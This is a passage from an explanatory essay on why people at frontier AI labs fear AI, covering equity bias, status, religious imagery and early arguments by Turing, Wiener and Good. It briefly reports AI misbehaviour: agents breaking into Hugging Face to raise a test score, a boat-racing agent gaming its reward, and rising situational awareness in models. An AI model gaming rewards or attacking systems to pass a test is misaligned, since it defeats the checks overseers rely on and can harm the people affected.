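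The first part of this defence is weak. We would expect a biased person not to notice the bias, and the bargainers who had heard about the self-serving bias also thought it didn't apply to them. The second part is more plausible. If working for one side can bias people who have orders to be fair, colleagues and job titles could well influence beliefs more than the share price does.

Carlsmith came closer to doing what helped the business students, who became less biased after listing the weaknesses in their own case. Much of his essay consists of objections to his decision, including the possibility that Anthropic does more harm than good. The comparison is imperfect because the students made their lists before committing to an estimate, whereas he published his after accepting the job. He had also put many of his opinions about AI on record before he owned any Anthropic shares. In a few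 years, anyone can check whether those opinions have changed in a way that suits a shareholder, though he might also change his mind for good reasons.

Some employees have promised to give away shares. The colleague who was unworried about bias had made a legally binding pledge to give half to charity, the most that Anthropic would match. According to another commenter, the company adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early employees give, on up to half of their equity. It matches later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter of their equity.

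A pledge makes the employee less rich, but it doesn't change which future they should hope for. Suppose the employee in the earlier invented example joined early and pledged half of her shares.

| What happens to AI | Her shares are worth | She keeps | Charities receive, with the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| It proves ordinary | $1 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| It proves powerful and manageable | $10 million | $5 million | $20 million |
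| Governments halt it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

If she cares about the charities, she may want the powerful outcome even more than before, and now for generous reasons. The same is true of the founders. Someone who plans to spend $20 billion on good causes has a good excuse for thinking that the company should keep growing, and may be right. But as one commenter told Carlsmith's colleagues, being a rich philanthropist is pointless if the world ends before you spend the money.

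A company could remove the financial motive by paying staff in cash instead of shares. Carlsmith considered whether labs should do this for everyone or only for people who work on safety. He was less sure about asking safety staff to give up their shares voluntarily, because that would be a large pay cut. Good researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose to work on making models more powerful.

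Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that elects a majority of the board and is run by "financially disinterested trustees". This arrangement suggests that Anthropic doubts shareholders can always judge impartially. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees, who have the most money at stake, can together overrule the trust.

### What nobody has measured

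Nobody appears to have published a study comparing what people at a frontier lab believe with how many shares they own. The case that equity influences belief rests on experiments with students, evidence from other kinds of negotiation, and what a few employees say about themselves. It is reasonable to suspect that shares have some effect, but there is no good basis for saying how large it is.

OpenAI's rules for its October 2025 share sale would have allowed a fairly good test. Staff could sell only shares they had held for at least two years, so those just past the cutoff could sell and those just short of it could not. The two groups probably differed in little except luck. If equity makes people resist the idea of a halt, those who had just sold a few million dollars of shares should have become slightly more open to it. An independent survey could have tested this by comparing the two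 groups' views.

Equity also can't explain all of the fear, because some of it came before the shares. Sam Altman first warned about AI before OpenAI existed, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with no shares to give anyone. Samuel Marks has remarked that senior employees of AI companies tend to be more concerned, which fits the equity explanation slightly better, since senior people usually own more shares. But they also know more about the models, and many have worried about AI for longer.

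The view that equity controls what people believe has the most trouble explaining people who gave up their shares. Jacob Coxon had been earning shares for only a few months when he resigned from Anthropic and lost them, but he could have become much richer by staying. On that view, he should have found a reason to think that the race was acceptable. There may be more people like him than the public knows, because some who leave say less than they believe when an exit agreement puts their shares at risk.

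His departure also shows how a lab's staff could fit the theory's prediction even if owning shares had never changed anyone's mind. If everyone who decided that the race was unacceptable left and gave up their shares, nearly all the remaining staff would own shares and think it right to continue.

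## What part do status and social class play?

The Anthropic employee who felt unmoved by owning shares thought that a social circle and a prestigious job were stronger sources of bias. Status could make someone afraid of AI in two ways. Fear can bring standing, because a person who warns about the most important technology in history takes a place near the centre of that history. People may also be afraid of losing the standing they already have. Someone who has been admired all their life for being intelligent may be alarmed by the thought of something more intelligent.

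These accounts predict different things. If expressing fear raises people's status, they should express more of it to listeners who admire it than to listeners who laugh at it. If the fear comes from a threat to their status, how much they express should depend less on the audience, and the most frightened people should be those whose self-respect depends most on being clever.

### Where the opinions form

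In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe the community where many of these opinions took shape as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed says she asked her colleagues at the time why the study would matter if the community had dissolved a year later. The community kept growing even after Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt.

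The researchers analysed four places where the community works: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and debates the future of humanity online. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. The researchers say many real careers look much like this.

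Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that people post research on the forums without peer review and that others build on it very quickly because they think the matter is urgent. She said the money comes from technology billionaires and a few philanthropies. It pays for fellowships, boot camps, think tanks and even polling organisations, which produce statistics on how much of the public thinks AI will kill everyone. A student who passes through this network may end up earning $400,000 a year working on alignment at Anthropic.

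Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reads Ahmed's study as showing that AI safety researchers rely heavily on trust and reputation and risk all coming to think alike. Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent test of its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations seriously. The sample was very small, one person coded it, and it included no papers from other parts of AI for comparison. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar but gentler criticism, suggesting that these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

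Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that the community's members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas will keep influencing the debate. They argue that anyone who wants to evaluate those ideas has to understand how the community fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge.

The study gives a good reason to discount agreement among people who worry about AI. If a hundred people learned to worry from the same three books and the same forum, they did not reach their views independently. But the study does not show that the books are wrong. Climate scientists also share textbooks, compete for grants and care about their reputations, and they are still right that the planet is warming.

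It also describes a community that only partly overlaps with the labs. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in this movement and now attacks it, told Hendrix that many people at the labs either reject its worldview or don't know how close to it they are. Torres knows people at DeepMind who are critical of it and simply work on specific problems. Even inside the community, membership and belief can come apart. Ahmed kept meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise while saying that they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it supplies much of the money.)

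### The reward for being afraid

Ahmed thinks the work comes with a "self aggrandizing hero narrative". Her example is the watermark, a hidden signal that would let a teacher tell whether ChatGPT wrote an essay. She considers this a useful but limited fix to a company's product, and wonders why people doing such ordinary work need to believe that history will remember them for it. The story is flattering and may help keep people in work that is dull or, for volunteers, unpaid.

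Safety work brings some public recognition. According to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from the safety field. Ahmed thinks this is misleading because readers could mistake a niche opinion for the consensus. Jasmine Sun, the writer who interviewed lab researchers off the record, told 80,000 Hours that technical safety work has high status among technical researchers, partly because people as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton are warning about AI.

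The desire for importance explains the belief that AI is enormously powerful much better than it explains the belief that AI is dangerous. A researcher who expects AI to cure every disease has just as grand a role in history as one who expects it to kill everybody. The one thing fear adds is the role of guardian, who can feel that everyone's survival depends on them, whereas an optimist's colleagues could build the cure without the optimist.

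The history also fits this account poorly. Ahmed says that many people joined the community because they wanted somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma, and the community's own career advisers used to describe AI safety as neglected. Taking up the subject in 2010 was a poor way to win general admiration. But someone could still have done it to win the esteem of a small group, and most people care more about what thirty friends think of them than about what the public thinks. Andrew Ng's idea that praise for a mild warning encourages a stronger one would also apply in a group that small.

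Nobody appears to have done the study needed to show that social standing produces fear of AI, which would have to follow the same people for years. The case would be strong if their estimates of the risk of catastrophe rose when they joined circles that admire high estimates, fell when they left, and didn't change in response to news about AI.

In 2024, Ahmed suggested a rougher test, which was to wait three to five years and then see whether people who had expected either disaster or utopia within that time had "some new excuse". That period ends in 2027 at the earliest. After the Hugging Face break-in and METR's findings, these people have not yet had to explain a failed prediction.

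### "Doomer" as an insult

Sun has written that "doomer" is the lowest-status label a person can have in Silicon Valley. She said in her interview that she meant mainly among investors and start-up founders, who still make up most of the technology industry. Nearly all of them believe that technological progress is good and that it is the only thing that has ever made people richer and freer. In their eyes, a doomer is a pessimist who would have banned the Industrial Revolution and left everyone on the farm.

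Some founders go further and advertise their lack of scruples, which Sun calls "vice signaling". The start-up Mechanize says it will automate all human labour, and another start-up, Cluely, uses the slogan "Cheat on everything". Sun worries that young people who want to look like serious builders will avoid safety work because their peers call it doomery.

The insult "doomer" is weaker inside the labs, where many employees fit any definition of the word, than in Washington. Sun says that the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks have tied concern about AI to "woke" politics, so that a Republican who worries about superintelligence may sound like someone who wants to censor Facebook. Journalists mock the fear for a different reason. They think the people who share it have been fooled by the companies' hype. Senior media people have told Sun that holders of Tarbell fellowships, which support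 journalists who cover AI, are shills for Anthropic.

Ahmed complains about the same kind of fellowship from the other side, saying philanthropists use it to place sympathetic journalists in major newsrooms. Both women may be right, since a grant can get a journalist a job in a newsroom where colleagues don't respect them.

One executive may have to please several of these audiences in a week. Investors may prefer a founder who sounds confident, while talented researchers may prefer one who sounds worried. Sun thinks that in the labs' early years an executive with little interest in safety might have pretended to care a great deal, because many of the best researchers really cared about it. But Jacob Coxon said that executives sound calmer in the press than they feel. We can therefore learn more from executives when they tell an audience something it doesn't want to hear.

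The pattern across these circles is roughly what we would expect if people pick up their level of fear from those around them, but also if they join circles that already match their views. A frightened engineer would rather work on safety at Anthropic than join a start-up whose slogan is about cheating. Founders may also be less afraid simply because they haven't seen the labs' unreleased models.

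### The fear of something cleverer

The idea that the people who build AI fear it because it threatens their status appears more often as an aside than as a developed theory. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) wrote in brackets that billionaires like Elon Musk saw nothing wrong with ruthless competition until they imagined that "someone else might be better at it". *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues' study of podcast arguments, also records the argument that the fear comes from status anxiety.

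The status explanation is somewhat plausible. Frontier labs select people for intelligence, pay them very large sums for it and surround them with others who prize it. A machine that does the same work better threatens their status as well as their salary. Jakub Pachocki may have felt this during his sobering night at the office in 2023, though he could equally have been thinking that smarter machines might be hard to control.

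If the account is right, fear should vary with what people base their self-respect on. Within one lab, a brilliant mathematician who bases it on that talent should be more afraid than an equally well-informed colleague who bases it mostly on family or church. Psychologists could test this with existing questionnaires that measure how far people's self-esteem depends on their abilities. In interviews by Field and colleagues, far fewer researchers worried about people losing their jobs or relevance than about automated research making other dangers worse. This is weak evidence that wounded pride is a minor theme, though people may be reluctant to admit it to an interviewer.

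Some of the people who most admire intelligence are hardly afraid of AI. Sun says that some who don't mind whether humans stay in control believe a more intelligent species is more deserving. They accept that a machine will outrank them. Yann LeCun, who has as much intellectual standing to lose as anyone in the field, thinks the danger is exaggerated.

Fear of losing status is also different from fear of being killed. A professor overtaken by a gifted student may feel old and useless, but he doesn't usually fear for his life. Status anxiety could explain dread about a world in which human intelligence no longer matters. But it could explain why someone puts the chance of extinction at 10% only if they also assume that a superior being will treat its inferiors badly.

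### Companies as the model for the monster

Chiang's main argument supplies that assumption. He starts with an example from Musk in which people tell an AI to pick strawberries, and it improves itself until it concludes that the best way to get more is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, so Chiang asks why many technologists don't.

Chiang argues that technologists picture superintelligence as a ruthless monopolist because that is what they have been. In his account, a start-up pursues a single goal, tries to grow exponentially, destroys its competitors and ignores the damage. A superintelligence could take almost any form, he says, including a kindly genie or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans, but technologists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". The AI they imagine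 also lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's conduct is a good idea. Chiang thinks the people who run corporations are capable of insight, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

Chiang does not accuse anyone of lying. He reasons that if the warnings were a trick to distract the public from what Facebook and Google do with its data, Mark Zuckerberg should be issuing the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was "actually pretty complacent about AI". This is a fair point against the marketing theory, but it also weakens Chiang's own theory that executives fear AI because they see their own conduct in it. Zuckerberg ran the company whose motto was "Move fast and break things", which Chiang uses as an illustration, so by that theory he should have been among the most frightened.

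Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) gives what I think is the best reply: the likeness between a powerful AI and a ruthless company is real but has a more general cause. Evolution favours reproduction, politics favours getting elected, and capitalism favours money. Each is an optimisation process, which pushes towards one goal and ignores everything else. If a powerful AI were another such process, it would resemble a ruthless company whether or not the person describing it knew any capitalists.

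The Hugging Face break-in strengthens this reply. Agents attacked a company for the sake of a test score, which is a small, real version of the strawberry story a billionaire imagined. A defender of Chiang could answer that a company in a race had trained the agents to chase scores. But if machines resemble the companies that make them, that would be a reason to fear the machines.

Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, extend the argument from executives to everybody. They argue that fears of AI are really about capitalism, which people reimagine as an autonomous intelligent agent. What the fear means depends on a person's class. For workers, they suggest, an AI uprising may stand for alienation, in which the tools people have made return as an alien power over them. The same story can also express a fear of revolution, which makes more sense for someone who owns property.

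The book connects this to how employers use AI. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Why We Fear AI*, it says that companies describe their purpose as higher productivity, but that this is tied to two other aims, automating the supervision of staff and cutting wages by making more people able to do each job. Software that scores every conversation can make a call-centre worker feel that a machine is in charge, even if the worker has no theory of superintelligence. Villarreal (2025), in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, sees merits in the book but argues that it relies so heavily on familiar ideas from the academic left that it shuts out a broader discussion of AI.

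The theory fits lab staff less neatly than it fits workers elsewhere. They are employees who may automate themselves out of a job, and many are also shareholders with millions of dollars at stake, so they should have the fears of both classes. They also talk about class quite openly, and young people in San Francisco say they are afraid of falling into a "permanent underclass". It is unclear why they would need to disguise that fear as a story about extinction.

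Sun's description of AI's populist opponents supports the same conclusion. Labour organisers, social conservatives and environmentalists told her, in effect, that AI was one more way for a wealthy few to gain control at everyone else's expense. They fear concentrated economic power and say so. Sun distinguishes this from the fear among safety researchers that technical features of AI might make it uniquely dangerous. Torres, who has no wish to flatter the labs, adds that the profit motive explains only half of why the labs exist, or maybe less, and the rest comes from their founders' beliefs about the future.

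The main difficulty with both class theories is that an interpreter can read almost any monster as a symbol of capitalism. An experiment could make the theories more precise. Half the staff of a lab would read about a powerful new model that belongs to a listed company. The other half would read about an identical model, with the same safety measures and schedule, that belongs to a public laboratory with no shareholders. If the fear is about capitalism, the second group should think a loss of control much less likely. If both groups give similar answers, they are probably afraid of the model itself.

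### What people keep to themselves

All these accounts depend on knowing who is afraid, and status can hide that. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants or thinks because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Millions of people disliked their governments but applauded in public, and each thought the others' applause was sincere. When a few people protested and went unpunished, others found it safer to join them, and the apparent support vanished within weeks.

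A little more caution in one person can keep many others silent. Suppose ten researchers are privately afraid. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second researcher instead waits for two people to speak, only the first ever does, although all ten are as frightened as before.

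The events of September 2026 looked a little like this, but Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks had already signed the July letter, so neither had been hiding much.

Conformity can also make people sound more frightened than they are. Kuran noted that after the revolutions, people who had been comfortable under the old governments claimed to have always hated them. Dario Amodei has said that he mostly agrees with Coxon, so an ambitious Anthropic employee who never worried about AI may find it useful to claim that they always did. Statements staff made before September are therefore better evidence of their private opinions than later ones.

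There are signs that people conceal both their worry about AI and their doubts about that worry. Some staff signed the July letter anonymously, even though their leaders supported it. Ahmed told Hendrix that forum users sometimes advise one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls that some people urged his campaign group, ControlAI, to talk about "current issues" instead of extinction. The group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers anyway, and 112 backed its campaign, so the advisers seem to have overestimated how much candour would hurt it. Navaie cites a critic within the field who warns that deference to high-status figures could stifle unconventional ideas, which would include the idea that those figures are too worried.

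Sun pays attention to memes like the permanent underclass because she thinks they are a "release valve" for things people feel unable to say. Such jokes show that an idea is circulating, but people can easily deny meaning them, so it's unclear how many believe it.

A better method is the list experiment, which survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. Half the staff of a lab would see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and report only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, "I think my company should stop training more powerful models." If the first group averaged 1.8 and the second 2.2, about 40% of the second group would agree with the fifth statement, but nobody could tell who they were.

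The researchers would then ask a third group directly, by name, whether they agreed with the fifth statement. If only 20% agreed, many staff would be hiding their fear, whereas 60% agreement would mean that many were feigning it. With 400 people in each group, the list estimate could easily be wrong by 14 percentage points, so the method would detect only a large difference. Asking everyone what share of their colleagues they expect to agree would also help. If staff guessed 10% when the true figure was 40%, the frightened ones would think they were nearly alone when many of their colleagues shared their fear.

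## Why do they describe AI as a god, an alien or a creature?

Some people who build AI talk about it as if it came from outside the ordinary world. Sam Altman has spoken of "magic intelligence in the sky" and Elon Musk of a "digital god", according to Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*. Musk has also said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Jakub Pachocki called his September essay *An Alien Mind*. According to National Catholic Reporter, Geoffrey Hinton thinks religion will be in trouble "if we create other beings".

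Such language describes AI as supramundane, meaning above or beyond the ordinary world. People buy a tool, repair it and argue about who should pay when it breaks. A supramundane AI instead arrives like a god or a visitor from another planet, and people have little say in whether it saves or destroys them.

Not everyone who uses these words means all of this. A demon is malicious, but an alien may just think in ways people find hard to follow. A creature can sometimes be tamed. Pachocki's definition of alignment has nothing supernatural in it. We have to look at the claims a speaker makes alongside the image to learn what they believe.

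### Jack Clark's creature

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, gave the fullest version in the October 2025 Berkeley talk that provoked David Sacks's charge of fear-mongering. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) remembers fearing as a child that the shapes in his dark bedroom were creatures. When he turned on the light, he saw a pile of clothes, a bookshelf or a lampshade. With AI, he says, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real.

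Clark calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He says people who describe it as just a tool want everyone to stop paying attention to it. He also says anyone who believes the creature isn't real is "guaranteed to lose", which treats doubt itself as dangerous. He doesn't say what evidence would convince him that AI isn't a creature.

Before publishing the talk, he added a note that makes the image much more modest. An audience member had asked whether his argument depended on AI systems really being sentient, and he answered that it did not at all. He is scared because something very complex happens inside these systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. He compares building them to growing a plant, in that developers set up the right conditions and get something more complicated than they could have designed.

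One of the three kinds of evidence Clark offers is situational awareness, a model's tendency to act as though it knows that it is a model and what situation it is in. He asks his audience to imagine a hammer that comes off the production line and says that it is a hammer. Anthropic's tests had found that signs of situational awareness increased sharply in Sonnet 4.5, which the company had released the month before.

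He also recalls an AI agent that he and Dario Amodei wrote about in 2016. OpenAI had trained it to get a high score in a boat-racing video game. The agent found a barrel that was worth points and drove its boat in circles to hit it again and again, crashing into walls and catching fire, without finishing the race. Finally, he points out that AI systems had begun to write parts of the software that developers use to train the next systems.

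The boat is good evidence that training can reward the wrong thing. But it is odd evidence that AI is like a creature, because the agent was a fairly simple program that did what its score rewarded. Clark says the boat is no different from a language model trained on a confusing measure of helpfulness. If so, the danger is a machine that follows a bad instruction too well, which is almost the opposite of a creature with a will of its own.

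Situational awareness fits the image better, though a model trained on a lot of text about AI might talk as if it were aware without being aware of anything. Clark accepts this, but he goes beyond his evidence when he says that an increasingly self-aware system will "surely eventually" think about how it wants to be designed, though two sentences later he says only that he can't rule it out.

Six months earlier, Clark had made a similar point without the image of a monster. In a passage about Google DeepMind's research plans, quoted by Willison (2025), he imagines Ford publishing a list of long-term research problems that includes "Car as an adversary". When asked what this means, Ford explains that a car might decide to start running over crowds. The joke works because AI companies do treat their own product as a possible opponent.

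Clark's remedies are ordinary too. He wants the public to force companies to share data on jobs, children's safety and misaligned systems. These are the kinds of rules governments make for banks and drug companies.

### Heaven with computers

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a set of beliefs he found in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) argues that Moravec and Kurzweil mostly reject the God of Judaism and Christianity but keep the plot of ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation.

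| Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Good people suffer in a world where evil is strong | Minds suffer in bodies that learn slowly and die |
| God will soon defeat evil, as he has always planned | Evolution and technology will soon produce superhuman machines, inevitably |
| A perfect kingdom replaces this world | Minds live in cyberspace, and intelligence spreads through the universe |
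| The saved receive glorious new bodies | People copy their minds into machines and live forever |
| The dead rise again | Machines simulate the dead so well that the copies count as the same people |

Geraci says these ideas gained prestige as they moved from popular books and science fiction into magazines, engineering societies and government. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on the "Singularity", the moment when machine intelligence quickly overtakes ours. Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA site with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003. According to Geraci, advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology.

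The parallels in the table are close, but the claim about money is weaker. Congress had plenty of other reasons to fund nanotechnology, and Geraci gives no evidence that it would have spent less without the promise of immortality. He also admits that most robotics research doesn't depend on such promises. When he visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these promises.

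These books also don't easily explain the fear inside the labs, because Moravec and Kurzweil were hopeful. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) reduces Apocalyptic AI to four beliefs: that mind and body are separate, that biological minds are a painful limitation, that a glorious world of computation will replace this one, and that people will enter it by uploading their minds. Clark's talk contains none of the four. It does resemble an apocalypse in the word's original sense of an unveiling, since he wants people to turn on the light and look.

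Warnings about AI also end differently from apocalyptic predictions. The Social Science Research Council divides those predictions into stages, the last of which is a perfect new age that rewards believers. Evan Hubinger gives a probability that AI kills all humans, an outcome that would reward nobody.

Some people both fear superintelligence and hope for a paradise. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic people in the field, also hopes that humanity will achieve perfect health and immortality. For someone like him, a bad superintelligence would destroy the present world and prevent the future he hopes for. That could make the fear stronger, but a person can be afraid of dying without expecting to live forever.

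Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests that people can see a spirit in a machine without fearing it. In Shinto, spiritual power can exist in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that an inventor had built for a celebration of the emperor's accession. Geraci thinks this heritage helps to explain why the Japanese welcome robots. If he is right, the fear also requires a belief that the machine will end the existing world. But he says the evidence from Japan is tentative, and an industrial robot is much less threatening than a superintelligence.

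### Seven movements in one acronym

Ali (2019), who teaches computing at the Open University, criticises Geraci for paying too little attention to race. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make race and eugenics central to their own account. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, which Torres lists in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

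- Transhumanism aims to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that technology, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, will soon change the world faster than people can understand.
- Cosmism expects people to merge with technology and spread through the universe.
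- Rationalism, in this sense, is the community that grew out of Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and tries to reason better.
- Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the people who may live in the far future.

Torres traces the history through people as well as ideas. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both belonged to the early Extropian movement. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, members of its community turned to ethics, and some effective altruists developed longtermism in the early 2010s. Longtermists then pioneered AI safety research. Jaan Tallinn, whom Torres counts among them, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded two organisations that study or campaign about existential risk. Arc quotes Altman's joke that Yudkowsky has done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence, which suggests that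 the warnings also drew people into building it.

Torres describes AI as a substitute for religion. In this account, atheists who missed the meaning and hope of traditional faith decided to build heaven themselves, with a superintelligence as its god, or as a demon if it turned against them.

Longtermism can make the demon seem much worse. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people. If we accept that figure and count each of those lives equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion would save 10^40 lives on average, far more than the eight billion people alive today. Torres fears that people could use such calculations to justify almost any harm to the living.

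But hardly anyone needs to count future lives to be afraid. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive now already amounts to an expected 800 million deaths. Ozy Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people who have reorganised their lives around AI risk generally think the danger is likely and close. They are not responding to a one-in-a-billion chance multiplied by an enormous future.

The charge about eugenics is more serious. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence comes from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that its racism and ableism remain common in the movement. Torres points out that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom once claimed on the Extropian mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white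 people. He later apologised for a racial slur in the message but, according to Torres, did not retract the claim. He has also listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children.

These are good reasons to distrust the movement's ideas about intelligence and about which lives are worth most. They do much less to explain why an engineer who joined OpenAI from another software company is afraid of a model that hacks its way out of a test. That engineer may never have heard of Huxley, and knowing where the fear came from would not show that it was mistaken.

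Brennan concedes that the acronym helps outsiders understand Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose broad agreement about elections and free speech would be striking to a medieval peasant.

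But Brennan thinks Torres too often treats people who share the premises of a conversation as if they agreed on everything. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Torres's definition adds to the problem by counting anyone with links to more than one of the seven movements as a "TESCREAList". Someone who reads LessWrong and gives money for malaria nets on the advice of effective altruists could qualify without wanting to colonise space.

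The acronym TESCREAL has critics on the left too. Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) features two of them, James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh. In an essay whose title mentions conspiracy theories, they say that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology* applies the same kind of criticism to people who use the acronym, tracing their talk of millenarianism to Christian theology of the early and mid-twentieth century. If religious ancestry discredited an idea, it would discredit the ideas of both sides.

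*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records a simpler explanation from some AI ethics researchers, who say that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everybody else does first. This may be true of billionaires, but it is less convincing for lab staff, many of whom told Jasmine Sun that they also expect AI to put huge numbers of people out of work.

### The argument without heaven

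Religion is a weaker explanation for the fear of AI because some people reached that fear in another way. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci complains that the prophets of AI never properly explain how machines would get from answering emails to being godlike. But some of the founders of computing tried to explain those steps decades before Kurzweil's books.

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip human abilities. He said they would not die and could improve by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not suggest that they would bring salvation.

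The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), added a problem about goals in 1960. He pointed to a program that had learned to beat its author at draughts. Wiener reasoned that a machine that learns can do things its designer did not foresee, and may act too quickly for anyone to interrupt it, so people need to be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. The boat that Clark and Amodei wrote about in 2016 is a small example of this problem.

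In the mid-1960s, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described the feedback loop that worries Christiano. He reasoned that a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

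Whether the loop explodes depends on how much each round adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first machine improves its successor by 10 points on some scale of ability. If every later improvement is half the size of the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. If each is a fifth larger instead, ten rounds will add about 260 points, and the eleventh will add another 62. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but they can't show whether later improvements will shrink or grow.

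Some religion does appear in these men's work. Hunger for Wholeness, a podcast on which Geraci has appeared, includes Turing and Wiener among the figures who reveal a religious imagination in technology. Wiener wrote a book called *God & Golem, Inc.*, and Geraci and Robinson note that Good advised readers to take science fiction seriously. But Wiener's problem of choosing the right purpose remains without the golem, whereas most of what Kurzweil promised depends on eternal life.

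Today's lab staff have inherited both traditions, often from the same people. Yudkowsky spread both Good's argument and hopes of immortality. Someone who reads him may come to fear AI for either reason, and may not know afterwards which one convinced them.

### One premise, opposite feelings

Optimists and pessimists who see AI as something beyond the ordinary world both expect something enormous to arrive, but they disagree about whether it will be kind. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both groups and, in Geraci and Robinson's summary, argues that anxiety lies behind the optimists' hope as well as the pessimists' fear.

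The hopeful group met at a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, with about 60 people there at its busiest. One speaker said that technology should abolish suffering and make people happier from birth, and others expected humanity's successors to leave the Earth behind. Singler interpreted these hopes as a sign of distress about the present. When she suggested that the group's search for an ultimate good sounded rather like talk about God, its members strongly disagreed.

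The fearful examples came from LessWrong, where 84% of those who answered a question about religion in one survey held no religious views. In 2010 a member suggested that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who had known it could exist but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Others recognised it as a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, if it exists, is too terrible to risk. The episode shows that people with no religion can frighten themselves with something very like hell, although a few upset readers are not evidence that the community believed the story.

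Singler also offers an explanation for why people describe AI as a creature. The anthropologist Mary Douglas described dirt as "matter out of place", and Singler suggests that AI disturbs people because it seems to be mind out of place. People expect minds in other people and animals, and feel uneasy when a tool appears to have one. This explanation fits Clark's hammer well, but it also implies that people who chat with a talking machine every day will become less uneasy as they get used to it. Lab staff use the models more than almost anybody and became more worried in 2026, so unfamiliarity can't be the main cause of their fear.

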